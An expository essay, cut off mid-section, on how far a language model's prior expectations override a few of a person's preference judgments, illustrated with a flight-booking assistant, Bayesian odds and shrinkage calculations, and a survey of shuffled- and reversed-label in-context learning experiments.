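# Whether a language model's priors override a few human preference judgments

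## Learning a person's values from a few judgments

A language model is a program that predicts how a text will continue. An assistant built on such a model to recommend flights, films or laptops has to infer what a particular person wants, often from little evidence. For example, a traveller might have booked three flights through an assistant. The first time, the options were a ten-hour trip with two stops for $100, a seven-hour trip with one stop for $370, and a nonstop flight of under four and a half hours for $750. The traveller chose the $750 flight, and chose the most expensive flight on the next two bookings as well. If the model starts from the assumption that people want to pay less, these three choices may or may not be enough to change what the assistant recommends for the fourth booking.

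The three flights come from *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025), in which models acted as booking assistants for simulated users over five rounds. Each round offers three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The model recommends one and is then told which flight the user picked, but not the preferences behind the choice. The assumption about price is also realistic. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026), by two of the same researchers, gives "assuming everyone wants the cheapest option" as an example of the simple rules that models often fall back on.

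Value elicitation means finding out what a person or group values by asking them, observing their choices or collecting their ratings. A judgment is any choice, rating or label that a person gives and the model receives as evidence. "Values" here range from preferences about ticket prices to moral views. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had a model find out which news articles people would like to read and when, if ever, they think it ethical to steal a loaf of bread. They point out that on such matters there is no single correct behaviour for a model to learn in advance.

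### Where a model's expectations come from

Developers make a language model in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, they adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next word well across an enormous collection of text. That text includes hotel reviews, travel advice and complaints about fares, so the model acquires expectations about what people want from a flight. *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* uses Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, to argue that whenever several continuations fit the text so far, a model will lean towards the ones that are common in general.

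In the second stage, instruction training, developers adjust the weights further so that the model follows requests, typically using exemplary answers and people's ratings. This also shapes the model's expectations. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that this stage can give a model expectations so strong that examples hardly shift them, or that developers rely too heavily on tasks with one right answer.

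Neither stage involves the traveller. The assistant's information about the traveller comes from the prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers. Here the prompt contains three examples, each with a list of flights and the flight that the traveller took. Examples in a prompt can change the model's predictions without changing its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. The model's default prediction about a person is the one it makes before it receives any of that person's judgments.

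### Where models work from few judgments

An everyday example is the shopping feature described in OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025), which asks the shopper a few questions, such as what the budget is or who the item is for, and then offers products to mark as "Not interested" or "More like this". A handful of these judgments guides the rest of the search. The feature can also use ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, so that a search for a laptop takes into account that the shopper likes gaming. In June 2026 OpenAI began to roll out a new version of that memory, which carries context between conversations and updates old entries as time passes, as Gangwar (2026) reported in *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you*. According to Caswell (2026), in *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*, the resulting profile can include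 things the user never typed, so some of what the assistant holds about a person is already inferred.

A reward model scores candidate answers by how much people would like them, and developers use the scores to train other models. They usually fit the reward model to comparisons pooled from many people. A reward model for one person would have only that person's few comparisons. Sorensen and colleagues assembled tests that include a task of this kind, in which a model must predict someone's preferences among chatbot replies with at most three of their earlier preferences in the prompt.

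Another of their tasks concerns stand-ins for survey respondents: the model predicts one person's answers to the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire, from at most 21 other answers by the same person. (The ceilings are low partly because the prompts in these tests were short, about a thousand words or pieces of words.)

Models also conduct interviews. Anthropic built an interviewer on its model Claude to learn what people do with Claude's answers after a chat, which it expected would take many hundreds of interviews. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* covers 80,508 people in 159 countries, who talked to the interviewer in one week of December 2025. The interviewer asked everyone the same set of questions and adapted its follow-ups to their answers. Claude then sorted what each person most wanted from AI into a single category, based on that one conversation.

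The most obvious reason not to collect more judgments is that doing so takes people's time. Li and colleagues consider a method good if it keeps down a weighted sum of the time and mental effort it requires from a person and the mismatch between the model's choices and the ones the person would have made. Their participants answered for five minutes each, which can leave much about a person's preferences unclear. A plain statement of a preference can too. In their example, someone who enjoys reading about tennis may follow the professional circuit or may want to improve their own serve.

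Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) observe in *PersonaMem-v2* that most users treat a chatbot as a tool and do not tell it their preferences. A request to polish an email may reveal what the writer likes to eat, and an assistant has to notice this if it is to use it in recommending a restaurant later. It can also infer the wrong preferences, because people try out invented requests and paste in messages that somebody else wrote. Even people who do state a wish may not explain the reason for it. In Anthropic's interviews, some people began by saying they wanted to automate their email, but when the interviewer asked what this would make possible, they said they wanted more time with their families.

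### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Probability theory has a standard way to describe the traveller's case. Before the first booking, a reasoner assigns a probability to each preference the traveller might have: liking low fares, liking high fares, or not caring about the fare. These probabilities are the prior. A language model's prior comes from pretraining and later training. It is not written down anywhere, so researchers have to question the model or infer the prior from its behaviour.

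The likelihood is how probable a given judgment would be if the person had a given preference. Someone who likes expensive tickets would very probably take the $750 flight. But so would someone who hates changing planes or wants to arrive soon, since the $750 flight was also the fastest and the only nonstop one. The first booking is therefore weaker evidence about price than it looks. A choice between two flights that differ only in price would be direct evidence, as Qiu and colleagues note of single features in general. Their simulated users never make mistakes, so the likelihood is one if a preference fits the choice and zero if it does not. A real traveller may click on the wrong flight, or choose differently for a month because an employer is paying.

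After the judgments come in, the reasoner holds a revised set of probabilities, the posterior. Bayes' rule determines how far each judgment should move them. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) uses the same flight task and writes the updating as a chain, in which the posterior after one round is the prior for the next. An assistant with a memory may work similarly, since whatever it has stored about the traveller by June, right or wrong, is part of its starting point in July.

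A model's default prediction does not show how strong its prior is. Suppose one model gives a 60 percent probability to "this person wants the cheap flight" and another gives it 99 percent. Both will recommend the $100 ticket to a stranger, but after the person books three expensive flights, the models may well recommend different ones.

### Recognising a task and learning one

All this assumes that the model treats the bookings as evidence about the traveller, which it might not do. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways a model can use examples.

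In task recognition, the model uses the examples only to identify a familiar task, then answers from its prior. For example, a prompt might contain film reviews, each labeled positive or negative. Pretraining text contains many similar examples, so a model can recognize the task and label the next review sensibly, even if the prompt attaches the label "negative" to a review that calls the film great. Formally, the prediction depends on the collection of items and the collection of labels, but not on which label goes with which item.

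In task learning, the model learns from the examples a link between inputs and answers that it did not already assume. To isolate this, Pan and colleagues replaced the words "positive" and "negative" with arbitrary characters such as numbers or letters. They randomly reassigned the characters for every prompt because they had found that models tend to associate even "0" with "negative". If "B" stands for a good review in one prompt, the model can learn this only from the examples in that prompt.

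In the airport example, a model that only recognises the task would identify flight recommendation and propose the $100 ticket, just as it would for someone who had taken the cheapest flight three times. A model that learns the task would infer that this traveller books expensive flights. Experiments that shuffle or reverse the labels can help distinguish the two.

The line between recognition and learning is not clean. Pan and colleagues concede that a model which seems to learn a new link may be matching the examples to a concept from pretraining, which would make its learning an advanced kind of recognition. For example, business travellers and lovers of luxury are common in ordinary text, so a model might switch to more expensive flights because a person's bookings fit one of those types. Its choices would then suit a traveller of that type better than one who pays more for flights for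 some private reason and is thrifty about everything else.

Sorensen and colleagues draw a related distinction between using examples to bring out an ability a model already has, such as translation, and using them to steer it towards something new to it, such as one user's email style. For the second use, they argue, a model has to start with many possibilities open, then learn as much as it can from the examples while staying well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often it is right.

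### Minority preferences and atypical ones

A preference is a minority preference if few people in the relevant population hold it, and an atypical one if it lies far from the model's default prediction, however many people hold it. The model may therefore override a person's judgments even when many people share their preference.

The flight task separates how common a preference is among users from how typical it is under a model's prior. Each simulated user has one of five attitudes to each of the four features, ranging from a strong preference for low values to a strong preference for high ones. Qiu and colleagues include every combination except complete indifference, which makes 624 users. Of these, 250 want cheaper flights, 250 want more expensive ones and 124 don't care about price. Wanting to pay more is therefore as common as wanting to pay less in this admittedly odd population,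 but it is still atypical for a model whose prior favors cheap flights.

How atypical a person's preferences are depends on the model. Qiu and colleagues prompted two 2024 models for a user's likely preferences before any booking. Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers favoured cheaper, shorter and earlier flights. Gemma 2 9B's answers put a high probability on "no preference" for everything except the number of stops, though Qiu and colleagues caution that these stated beliefs may differ from the ones behind its recommendations. If the answers do reflect those beliefs, the traveller with the $750 ticket is further from Gemini's default than from Gemma's. Someone indifferent to price would match Gemma's default, despite presumably being rare among real flyers.

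A model's defaults can also vary with the information it has about the person beforehand, such as age or occupation. Jiang and colleagues gave their invented users some "anti-stereotypical" preferences. To check these, they showed a model each preference by itself, had it infer what sort of person would hold it, and compared the guess with the user they had in mind. This procedure measures how far a preference is from a model's expectations. Finding out how many real people of that description hold the preference would require data about people.

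### How many judgments the default is worth

Suppose that after three expensive bookings the assistant still recommends the $100 flight. This is an override, a prediction that stays at the default although the person's judgments point elsewhere. An override is warranted if a reasoner who updated correctly from the population prior, which matches how common each preference really is among the people concerned, would also have stayed with the default. It is unwarranted otherwise. Recommending the cheap flight might be warranted, for example, if nearly all travellers want low fares and most runs of expensive bookings come from people whose employer was paying.

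Prior weight is the number of judgments the default prediction counts for when it is averaged with the evidence. If the default is worth one judgment, two expensive bookings are enough to outweigh it. If it is worth thirty, it would still outweigh the evidence after several years of most people's flying. The question is how many judgments a language model's default is worth, for which people, and whether that is more than the real spread of preferences justifies. The differences between people matter because an average can hide them. A default worth thirty judgments does no harm to travellers who want the cheap flight anyway, so if most do, the assistant will have a good overall record even while it keeps offering ten-hour trips with two stops to a traveller who repeatedly books the expensive flight.

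## What Bayes' rule predicts when judgments are few

Whether three expensive bookings should change the recommendation depends on how rare the traveller's taste is and on how much more likely someone with that taste is to make those bookings than an ordinary traveller. Bayes' rule, stated in odds, multiplies these two factors. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false.

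posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the judgment if the person has the preference, divided by its probability if the person does not. If people with and without the preference are equally likely to make the judgment, the ratio is one and the odds don't change.

### How many judgments it takes

Suppose every booking is a choice between a cheap flight and a more expensive one, and there are two types of traveller. Type B makes up 5 percent of travellers and picks the more expensive flight with probability 0.8. The rest pick it with probability 0.3. The prior odds of type B are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19, and each choice of the more expensive flight multiplies them by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.67. The probability that a traveller is type B is about 27 percent after two such choices, 50 percent after three and 73 percent after four.

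Counting people gives the same result. Among 1,000 travellers, 50 are type B, and about 26 of them will pick the dearer flight three times in a row. About 26 of the other 950 will do the same. A traveller who picks the dearer flight all three times is therefore as likely to be type B as not.

After n dearer choices the posterior odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio to the power n. Setting this equal to one and taking logarithms gives the number of judgments needed to reach even odds:

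n = log(prior odds against the preference) / log(likelihood ratio)

For the traveller this is log 19 / log 2.67, or just over three, so the fourth booking makes type B more likely than not. If only one traveller in a thousand were type B, the formula would give 7.04, and it would take eight bookings. With a prior of zero, no number of bookings is enough, because zero times anything is zero.

Because of the logarithms, rarity is less of an obstacle than one might expect. In that example, type B became fifty times rarer, but the number of bookings only doubled. Ambiguous evidence can be a bigger obstacle. In the traveller's first booking, the $750 flight was also the fastest. If ordinary travellers pick the more expensive flight 60 percent of the time for its speed, the likelihood ratio drops to 1.33, and it takes eleven bookings even with the 5 percent prior.

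A cheap choice lowers the odds, multiplying them by 0.2/0.7, which cancels the effect of about 1.25 expensive choices. If the traveller's taste is stable, the order of the bookings doesn't matter, a property statisticians call exchangeability. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) use this property to derive a test of language models. The models they examined failed it in some settings.

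Multiplying the ratios also treats each booking as independent evidence. If one employer paid for all three trips, the bookings share a cause, and the assistant may learn little more from all three than from one.

### The default as a number of judgments

Two types are a crude picture of people, whose inclination to pick the dearer flight could lie anywhere between never and always. The usual way to describe uncertainty about such a rate is the Beta distribution, which has two parameters, α and β. They work like imaginary earlier bookings, α of them dearer and β of them cheap. When n real bookings come in, k of them dearer, one adds k to α and n − k to β. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, use this rule to work out what a language model ought to predict about a biased coin. The probability that the next booking is a dearer one comes to

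(α + k) / (α + β + n)

This is a weighted average of the default prediction, α/(α + β), and the observed rate, k/n. Their weights are α + β and n, respectively, so α + β is the prior weight.

Suppose the default probability that a user books the more expensive flight is 30 percent. With a prior weight of 10, three such bookings raise the prediction to 46 percent, which still favours the cheap flight, and it takes five in a row to pass 50 percent. With a weight of 2, the same three bookings raise the prediction to 72 percent. With a weight of 30, they raise it to only 36 percent, and it takes thirteen in a row to pass 50 percent.

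Marketing researchers have long used the same kind of average to estimate a shopper's tastes from a short purchase history. As Liu and Zhang (2026) explain in *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation*, the estimate combines the taste inferred from the shopper's own purchases with the average taste of all shoppers. Under this method, called shrinkage, the estimate falls back to the average taste when purchases are scarce and approaches the shopper's own record as they accumulate.

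A description in a prompt can also count as much as several examples. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) considers prompts that ask a model to predict the next number in a series. One sentence in the prompt gives a likely value for the series' mean, with a standard deviation of 30. The numbers scatter around the mean with a standard deviation of 60, so the sentence counts as much as 60²/30² = 4 of them. By the same reasoning, a line in a user profile such as "travels on business" might count as much as several bookings.

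Prior weight need not stay constant as judgments arrive. In the two-type example, the averaging formula would need a prior weight of about 17 to match the correct forecast after one more expensive booking, 10 after two, 6 after three and 4 after four. A reasoner who thinks in types keeps to the default at first, then abandons it quickly. Prior information can also gain weight. Nguyen and colleagues calculate the value of a very specific task description that has a 10 percent chance of being about the wrong task. It is worth fewer than five examples before any examples arrive and about 84 after a hundred, because by then the examples have shown whether the description is about the right task. An estimate of prior weight, which researchers have to infer from a model's answers, therefore means little unless the number of judgments is also given.

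### In-context learning as inference about a hidden task

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, by Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), gives an influential explanation of why a program that predicts text might follow Bayes' rule. Because documents are coherent, a biography that has given a name and a nationality will probably go on to an occupation, and a model that infers early that the text is a biography will predict the rest better. Pretraining therefore rewards a model for inferring the hidden property that ties a document together, which Xie and colleagues call a latent concept.

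Examples in a prompt can then trigger the same inference. If a prompt contains "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and ends with "Marie Curie was", the 2020 model GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". According to the theory, the two examples raise the probability of the concept in which nationalities follow names, and the model's prediction is an average over all concepts, weighted by their posterior probabilities. For the travel assistant, the latent concept would be the kind of person who makes these bookings.

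Xie and colleagues proved that such a model's predictions approach the best possible accuracy as the number of examples grows without limit. The proof assumes that the true concept appeared in pretraining and that it differs from the other concepts by enough to outweigh the confusion caused by stringing unrelated examples together. The researchers tested this by training small models on about ten million symbols generated by five random processes, each standing for a concept. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, but the models failed to learn from examples generated by five new processes.

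A guarantee that assumes endless examples is little help when there are only three bookings. Later work in the same tradition emphasizes the prior more. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), on the theory of deep learning, holds that the prior over tasks determines what a model can infer from a few examples, and that a correct learner should rely on it more when the examples are noisy. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) likewise treats in-context learning as inference over concepts learned in pretraining. In practice, as *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) points out, nobody knows or controls what the hidden variable is in a real model, let alone the prior over it.

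Actual models only approach the ideal that the theory describes. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found that models generally break Bayes' rule in context, though much less when they can reason at length and run code.

### A formula for the learning curve

If a model does infer a hidden task, it should be possible to predict how fast it learns. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a formula for this by applying Bayes' rule repeatedly. Each possible task has a prior probability ρ and gives the observed example a probability P. After n identical examples, a task's posterior probability is proportional to ρ × Pⁿ. The probability of seeing the same example once more is the average of the P values, weighted by these posteriors. With two tasks it is

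(ρ₁P₁^(n+1) + ρ₂P₂^(n+1)) / (ρ₁P₁^n + ρ₂P₂^n)

In the traveller example, the formula's tasks are the two types of traveller. One type has a prior of 0.05 and picks the more expensive flight with probability P = 0.8, while the other has a prior of 0.95 and P = 0.3. The formula gives a 32.5 percent chance that a stranger picks the more expensive flight. The chance rises to 44 percent after two such bookings, 55 percent after three and 66 percent after four.

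Real examples consist of many words or pieces of words, and some are more informative than others. Arora and colleagues therefore multiply n by an efficiency coefficient, K, which they estimate from the model's behaviour. If K is 1, every example has its full effect, and if K is 0.5, two bookings have the effect of one. With K at 0.5, the probability of type B is only 27 percent after four higher-priced bookings, a level it reaches after two when K is 1, and it takes seven bookings instead of four to pass 50 percent.

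The derivation makes the strong simplifying assumption that all the examples are identical. Three bookings of the more expensive flight fit this assumption if we ignore everything else about them. If a traveller took the expensive flight twice and the cheap one once, the examples are not identical, and we have to use Bayes' rule directly and multiply the separate likelihood ratios. The formula suits average behaviour over many prompts better than any one person's record.

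Arora and colleagues tested the Bayesian formula on small models they had trained on the kind of synthetic data Xie and colleagues designed. When they fitted the formula to whole learning curves, the typical error was 2.8 percent of the average value. Three formulas with no Bayesian basis did as well or slightly better, with errors of about 2.7 percent. The Bayesian formula extrapolated better. When fitted to the first 5 percent of each curve, it predicted the rest with an error of 4.9 percent, compared with 6.2 percent for the best alternative. This accuracy was partly due to a simplification that left fewer quantities to estimate, since the unsimplified version had an error of 18 percent.

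The fitted values were also plausible. The estimated priors were roughly equal, which matches the training data, where all five processes were equally common, and K tended to rise with the length of the examples. This is decent evidence that prior and efficiency are useful descriptions of how such models behave. It does not prove that the models perform Bayesian inference, and Arora and colleagues do not claim that it does, given how well the other formulas fit.

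### Five causes of an override

An assistant may keep recommending the cheap flight for different reasons. Four of them concern the probability it assigns to type B. That probability changes as follows when every booking is for a more expensive flight.

| Cause | After 2 bookings | After 3 | After 4 | After 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin evidence against a correct prior (5%) | 27% | 50% | 73% | 99% |
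| Prior narrower than the population (0.1%) | 0.7% | 2% | 5% | 72% |
| Updating too weak (5% prior, K = 0.5) | 12% | 19% | 27% | 73% |
| No probability for the preference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the prior is correct and the evidence is thin, relying mostly on the prior is not an error. The assistant keeps choosing the cheap flight after a user books two more expensive ones because most people who do that are still ordinary travellers, who usually prefer cheap flights. More bookings would show whether this user is an exception, and a single well-chosen question might too.

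A prior narrower than the population produces the same recommendation for a bad reason. The model may update correctly, but it treats a preference that one person in twenty holds as though one in a thousand held it. The prior can be too narrow even when a developer builds it from data about people. *Undertone* (2026) describes a system that predicts how someone will rate images after seeing about ten of their ratings. Its prior comes from 219 other raters. The system describes each person's taste with 391 numbers, but 219 people can differ from their average in at most 218 independent directions. In the remaining directions, the prior allows only tiny movements. The system therefore learns quickly about someone who differs from the average in ways the raters did, but its predictions for someone who differs in a way none of them did stay close to the average for much longer.

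Weak updating and a narrow prior are hard to tell apart from the final probability alone. In the table, the two have almost the same probability after eight bookings, but after four the probabilities are 5 and 27 percent, so telling them apart requires following the probability throughout learning. Weak updating is also not always a mistake. If an employer paid for the trips, a K of 0.5 may be closer to the truth than a K of 1.

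Sometimes a model cannot represent the traveller's preference. Suppose the traveller chooses flights by the type of aircraft, but the model considers only price, duration, stops and departure time. Its probability will then concentrate on whichever explanation based on those features fits the choices least badly. That may be the default or a new mistake, such as a preference for high fares. Liu and Zhang note, in discussing models pretrained on synthetic tables, that steadier predictions do not solve this problem, because accuracy depends on the prior giving enough probability to whatever produced the data.

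A language model is unlikely to assign a prior of exactly zero, since it gives some probability to nearly any text. But a prior of one in a billion would take 22 bookings at the higher price to overcome, so for most travellers it is effectively zero. A designer who specifies the prior explicitly can guard against this. The system in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) groups past users into recurring patterns and reserves part of its prior for people who fit none of them.

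The fifth cause arises in turning a belief into a recommendation. After seeing a traveller book the more expensive flight twice, a correct reasoner has raised the chance of another such booking from 32.5 to 44 percent. It still recommends the cheap flight because that remains the likelier choice, so anyone who sees only the recommendation cannot distinguish this from a complete failure to learn. A third such booking raises the chance to 55 percent and changes the recommendation, although it shifts the estimate only about as much as the first two did together. A more serious case is a model that has updated its estimate of the traveller but bases its recommendation on something else, such as a habit of suggesting low fares. Qiu and colleagues' warning that a model's stated beliefs may not be the ones behind its choices is important for this reason.

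### Who bears the errors

Even a reasoner with the right prior and perfect updating serves type-B travellers worse than everyone else. After three bookings, it recommends the more expensive flight only to people who chose it every time. It therefore gives the wrong recommendation to the 49 percent of type-B travellers who took a cheap flight at least once, compared with about 3 percent of other travellers. After eight bookings, these error rates fall to 20 percent and 1 percent. The default already suits other travellers, so only type-B travellers depend on their bookings to get the right recommendation.

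The overall success rate barely reflects this. Suppose 1,000 travellers have each made three bookings, and the assistant now recommends a flight for their fourth. The table shows how many would pick the recommended flight under three policies.

| Policy | All 1,000 travellers | The 50 of type B | The other 950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always recommend the cheap flight | 675 | 10 | 665 |
| Bayes' rule with the population prior | 680 | 25 | 655 |
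| Bayes' rule, treating both types as equally common | 620 | 37 | 583 |

An assistant that ignores the bookings scores almost as well overall as the ideal assistant, but for type B the ideal assistant is right two and a half times as often.

Statisticians have argued for half a century about how far a group average should override a few individual observations, and baseball is their standard example. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, a textbook chapter by Bradley Efron, uses the batting averages of 18 players after their first 45 attempts in the 1970 season to predict how they would bat for the rest of it. Pulling every player's average towards the group's cut the total squared error by 72 percent compared with using the averages unchanged. But it also pulled the estimate for Roberto Clemente, who led the list with .400, down to .294, and he batted .346 for the rest of the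 season. Efron writes of protecting individuals from this kind of error, which he calls "the tyranny of the majority".

Clemente's early batting average missed his final average by .054, and the shrunken estimate missed it by .052, so shrinkage did no harm in its most famous supposed failure. The effect of shrinkage is clearer in a simulation from *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, in which nine of ten quantities lay fairly close together and one lay far off. Shrinkage reduced the error for all nine and nearly doubled it for the outlier.

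One compromise is to limit how far the estimate can move from a player's own record. With such a limit, Clemente's prediction becomes .334, and by Efron's calculation the group loses only about a tenth of its gain. *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis* (Pericchi and Perez, 2026) obtains a similar effect by changing the shape of the prior. The usual bell-shaped prior pulls everyone towards the average by the same proportion, however exceptional they are. Making it wider would weaken the pull on everyone, including the people it helps. A prior with heavier tails, which gives extreme cases more probability, keeps the pull near the centre and relaxes it for those far away. With the heaviest tails tested, the prior's influence fades as a person's record moves further from the average.

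The last of these remedies, a heavy-tailed prior, needs a good deal of evidence about the person. Clemente's .400 average was based on 45 attempts. Three bookings provide little evidence of whether a traveller is exceptional or just had an employer paying.

### When staying with the default is justified

Overriding a few judgments when Bayes' rule warrants it produces fewer errors than any other policy, provided the prior is right and all errors matter equally. Data on real shoppers suggest that a population's habits help most when there is little evidence about the individual. Liu and Zhang used a model pretrained on synthetic tables to predict which of four yogurt brands people would buy, then trained it further on the whole group's purchases. The further training raised the share of correct predictions from 53 to 65 percent among shoppers with five to ten recorded purchases, while the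 share stayed at 95 percent among those with more than 40. This is what the theory predicts, though the first group was small and its improvement amounts to 11 purchases out of 93.

People with common tastes also deserve good recommendations. Treating both types as equally common gives type B twelve more correct recommendations and everyone else 72 fewer. On moral questions, the harm can be worse than an unsuitable flight, because a model that attributes a rare and extreme view to someone based on two answers may insult them.

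The fairness objection is that the errors fall on the same people each time, only because few others share their taste. If errors fell at random, each person could accept a policy that minimised the total. But a traveller who has to prove an unusual preference again in every new app may reasonably feel that the low average error doesn't benefit them.

Part of this dispute can be settled without changing beliefs. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a traveller is type B, but what to do about it also depends on how bad each mistake would be. In the example, each additional success with type B means about six fewer with other people. A designer who thinks a failure with type B is seven times as bad as one with anybody else should accept that exchange and choose the policy in the last row of the table, even while believing that type B is rare, but a designer who thinks it is only twice as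 bad should not. Pericchi and Perez show that a penalty that weighs errors about exceptional people more heavily can lead to exactly the same estimates as a prior with heavier tails. Stating the penalty is more honest, though, because other people can then dispute it.

The choice of population is harder to settle. Efron observes that learning from the experience of others always raises the question of which others. In Qiu and colleagues' simulated population, 40 percent of users wanted more expensive flights. If those users chose like type B and the rest like ordinary travellers, a single booking of a more expensive flight would raise the probability that a user prefers such flights to 64 percent. Recommending the cheap flight after two such bookings would then be an unwarranted override, although it was warranted when type B made up 5 percent of travellers.

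A language model's prior reflects the people who wrote its training text and rated its answers, who may differ from the people who use a booking assistant. The argument that relying on a prior leads to fewer errors applies to the population prior, so it supports a model's default only where someone has compared that default with what the users prefer.

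## Experiments that shuffle or reverse the labels

If an assistant keeps recommending the cheap flight after seeing three of a traveller's bookings, it may have treated the bookings as too little evidence to change its recommendation, or it may have used them only to identify its task as recommending a flight. The recommendations alone don't show which, so researchers who study in-context learning alter the examples in the prompt and see what changes.

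Suppose a prompt contains sixteen film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", followed by one more review for the model to label. A shuffled-label control pairs the same reviews and labels at random. If the model labels the last review as well as before, it recognised the task and answered from its prior. A reversed-label control labels every favourable review "negative" and every unfavourable one "positive". A model that then labels a favourable review "negative" must have learned this from the examples, since its prior favours "positive". Another version uses meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar", so the model can't use its prior to choose between them.

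Experimenters usually score the answers in a reversed-label test against the true labels, so accuracy near 100 percent means the model ignored the reversal, and accuracy near zero means it followed the reversal. With two labels, 50 percent is hard to interpret, because a model that guesses gets the same score as one that follows the reversal half the time.

### Random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave six models sixteen examples of a task, then replaced the examples' labels with random ones. The largest model was GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and they prompted each model in two ways. Across 26 datasets, random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average loss of 2.6 points on classification tasks and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions.

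In three of the four combinations of model and task type that Min and colleagues examined, prompts with only wrong labels kept at least 92 percent of the improvement that correctly labelled examples brought. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences did more harm, typically lowering scores by 3 to 16 points. The examples apparently helped by showing what kind of text to expect, which answers were possible and how to lay them out. Min and colleagues concluded that if learning means picking up the link between inputs and labels, language models do not learn new tasks from a prompt.

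Random labels are a weak test of whether a model would follow evidence against its priors. With two labels, about half of the random ones are correct by chance. The correct labels support the usual meaning about as strongly as the wrong ones support the reverse, so a perfect Bayesian choosing between the two meanings would keep roughly the same beliefs. It would change its answers only if it also considered that the labels might be random.

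The averages also don't show differences between tasks. Min and colleagues report a gap of nearly 14 points between correct and random labels for one model on sentences from financial news.

### What changes with size

Pan and colleagues suspected that the result depended on model size, since most of Min and colleagues' experiments used models with 13 billion parameters or fewer. They tested three model families, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on 16 datasets. Each prompt came in three versions, with correct labels, random labels, or arbitrary characters in place of the labels. Accuracy with random labels measures recognition alone, and accuracy with arbitrary characters measures learning.

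Even the smallest GPT-3 model showed recognition, scoring about 10 points better than guessing with eight randomly labelled examples. Adding examples or parameters didn't raise that accuracy much. Learning, tested with arbitrary characters as labels, depended more on model size. Small models did about equally badly however many examples they had, while the largest improved steadily. With sixteen examples, GPT-3 and a 66-billion-parameter version of Meta's OPT model did as well with arbitrary characters as with the correct words. Accuracy improved more slowly on harder tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

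Models can learn to use arbitrary characters as labels, for which they have no prior expectations. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023) tested whether they could also learn against their priors by reversing a growing share of the example labels, with sixteen examples of each label. When all the labels were reversed, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 against the original labels fell from 90.3 to 22.5 percent, which means that it followed the reversal on more than three-quarters of the items. The GPT-3 models fell only to the level of guessing, and the smaller models in other families hardly changed their answers. Larger models presumably have stronger priors too, but their ability to learn from examples seems to have grown faster.

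With reversed labels, the accuracy of Google's PaLM models, measured against the correct labels, fell to as little as 31 percent, which means they often followed the reversed examples. The instruction-trained versions, called Flan-PaLM, did not fall below the level of guessing. When the labels were "foo" and "bar", the instruction-trained versions did better than the originals, by 9.6 points in the smallest size. Instruction training made the models better at learning from examples when they had no prior about the labels, but less likely to follow examples that contradicted a prior. This is worrying because nearly all assistants have had such training.

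This loss does not seem inevitable, though. Text-davinci-002, which followed the reversal so well, was itself an OpenAI instruction-following model. And in *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023), several of the same researchers restored the ability with further training that made models treat labels as arbitrary symbols, although none of that training used reversed labels.

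A later replication, *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024), also found that larger models follow reversed labels more readily, with and without instruction training. It describes this as greater sensitivity to noise, and both descriptions are fair because a model that picks up an unusual rule from a few examples will also pick up mistakes in those examples.

*Unveiling In-Context Learning* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2024) tested a single wrong label rather than a consistent reversal, so its results don't necessarily contradict this. Models saw six examples, including the item they had to label with a wrong label attached. Smaller models tended to copy the wrong label, and larger ones tended to rely on what they knew from pretraining. If one example says that limes are gold and the others give normal colours, it is probably a mistake, whereas a set of examples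 that all break the usual rule in the same way probably reflects a new rule. A good learner should resist the single exception and follow the consistent pattern, and the two studies together suggest that larger models come closer to doing so. In the traveller's case, one odd booking is like the single wrong label, and a run of them is like the consistent reversal.

### Where reversed labels level off

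Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, disputed Min and colleagues' claim that models ignore the labels and Wei and colleagues' claim that large models can override their priors. After each example, until the prompt was full, they recorded the probability the model gave each label as well as the label it chose. A count of correct answers would miss a drop from 95 to 60 percent confidence in "positive", because the model's answer would stay the same. Measured by these probabilities, random labels almost always made predictions worse on tasks the model could do at all. Llama 2 70B, the strongest model they tested, did worse with random labels on all nine tasks.

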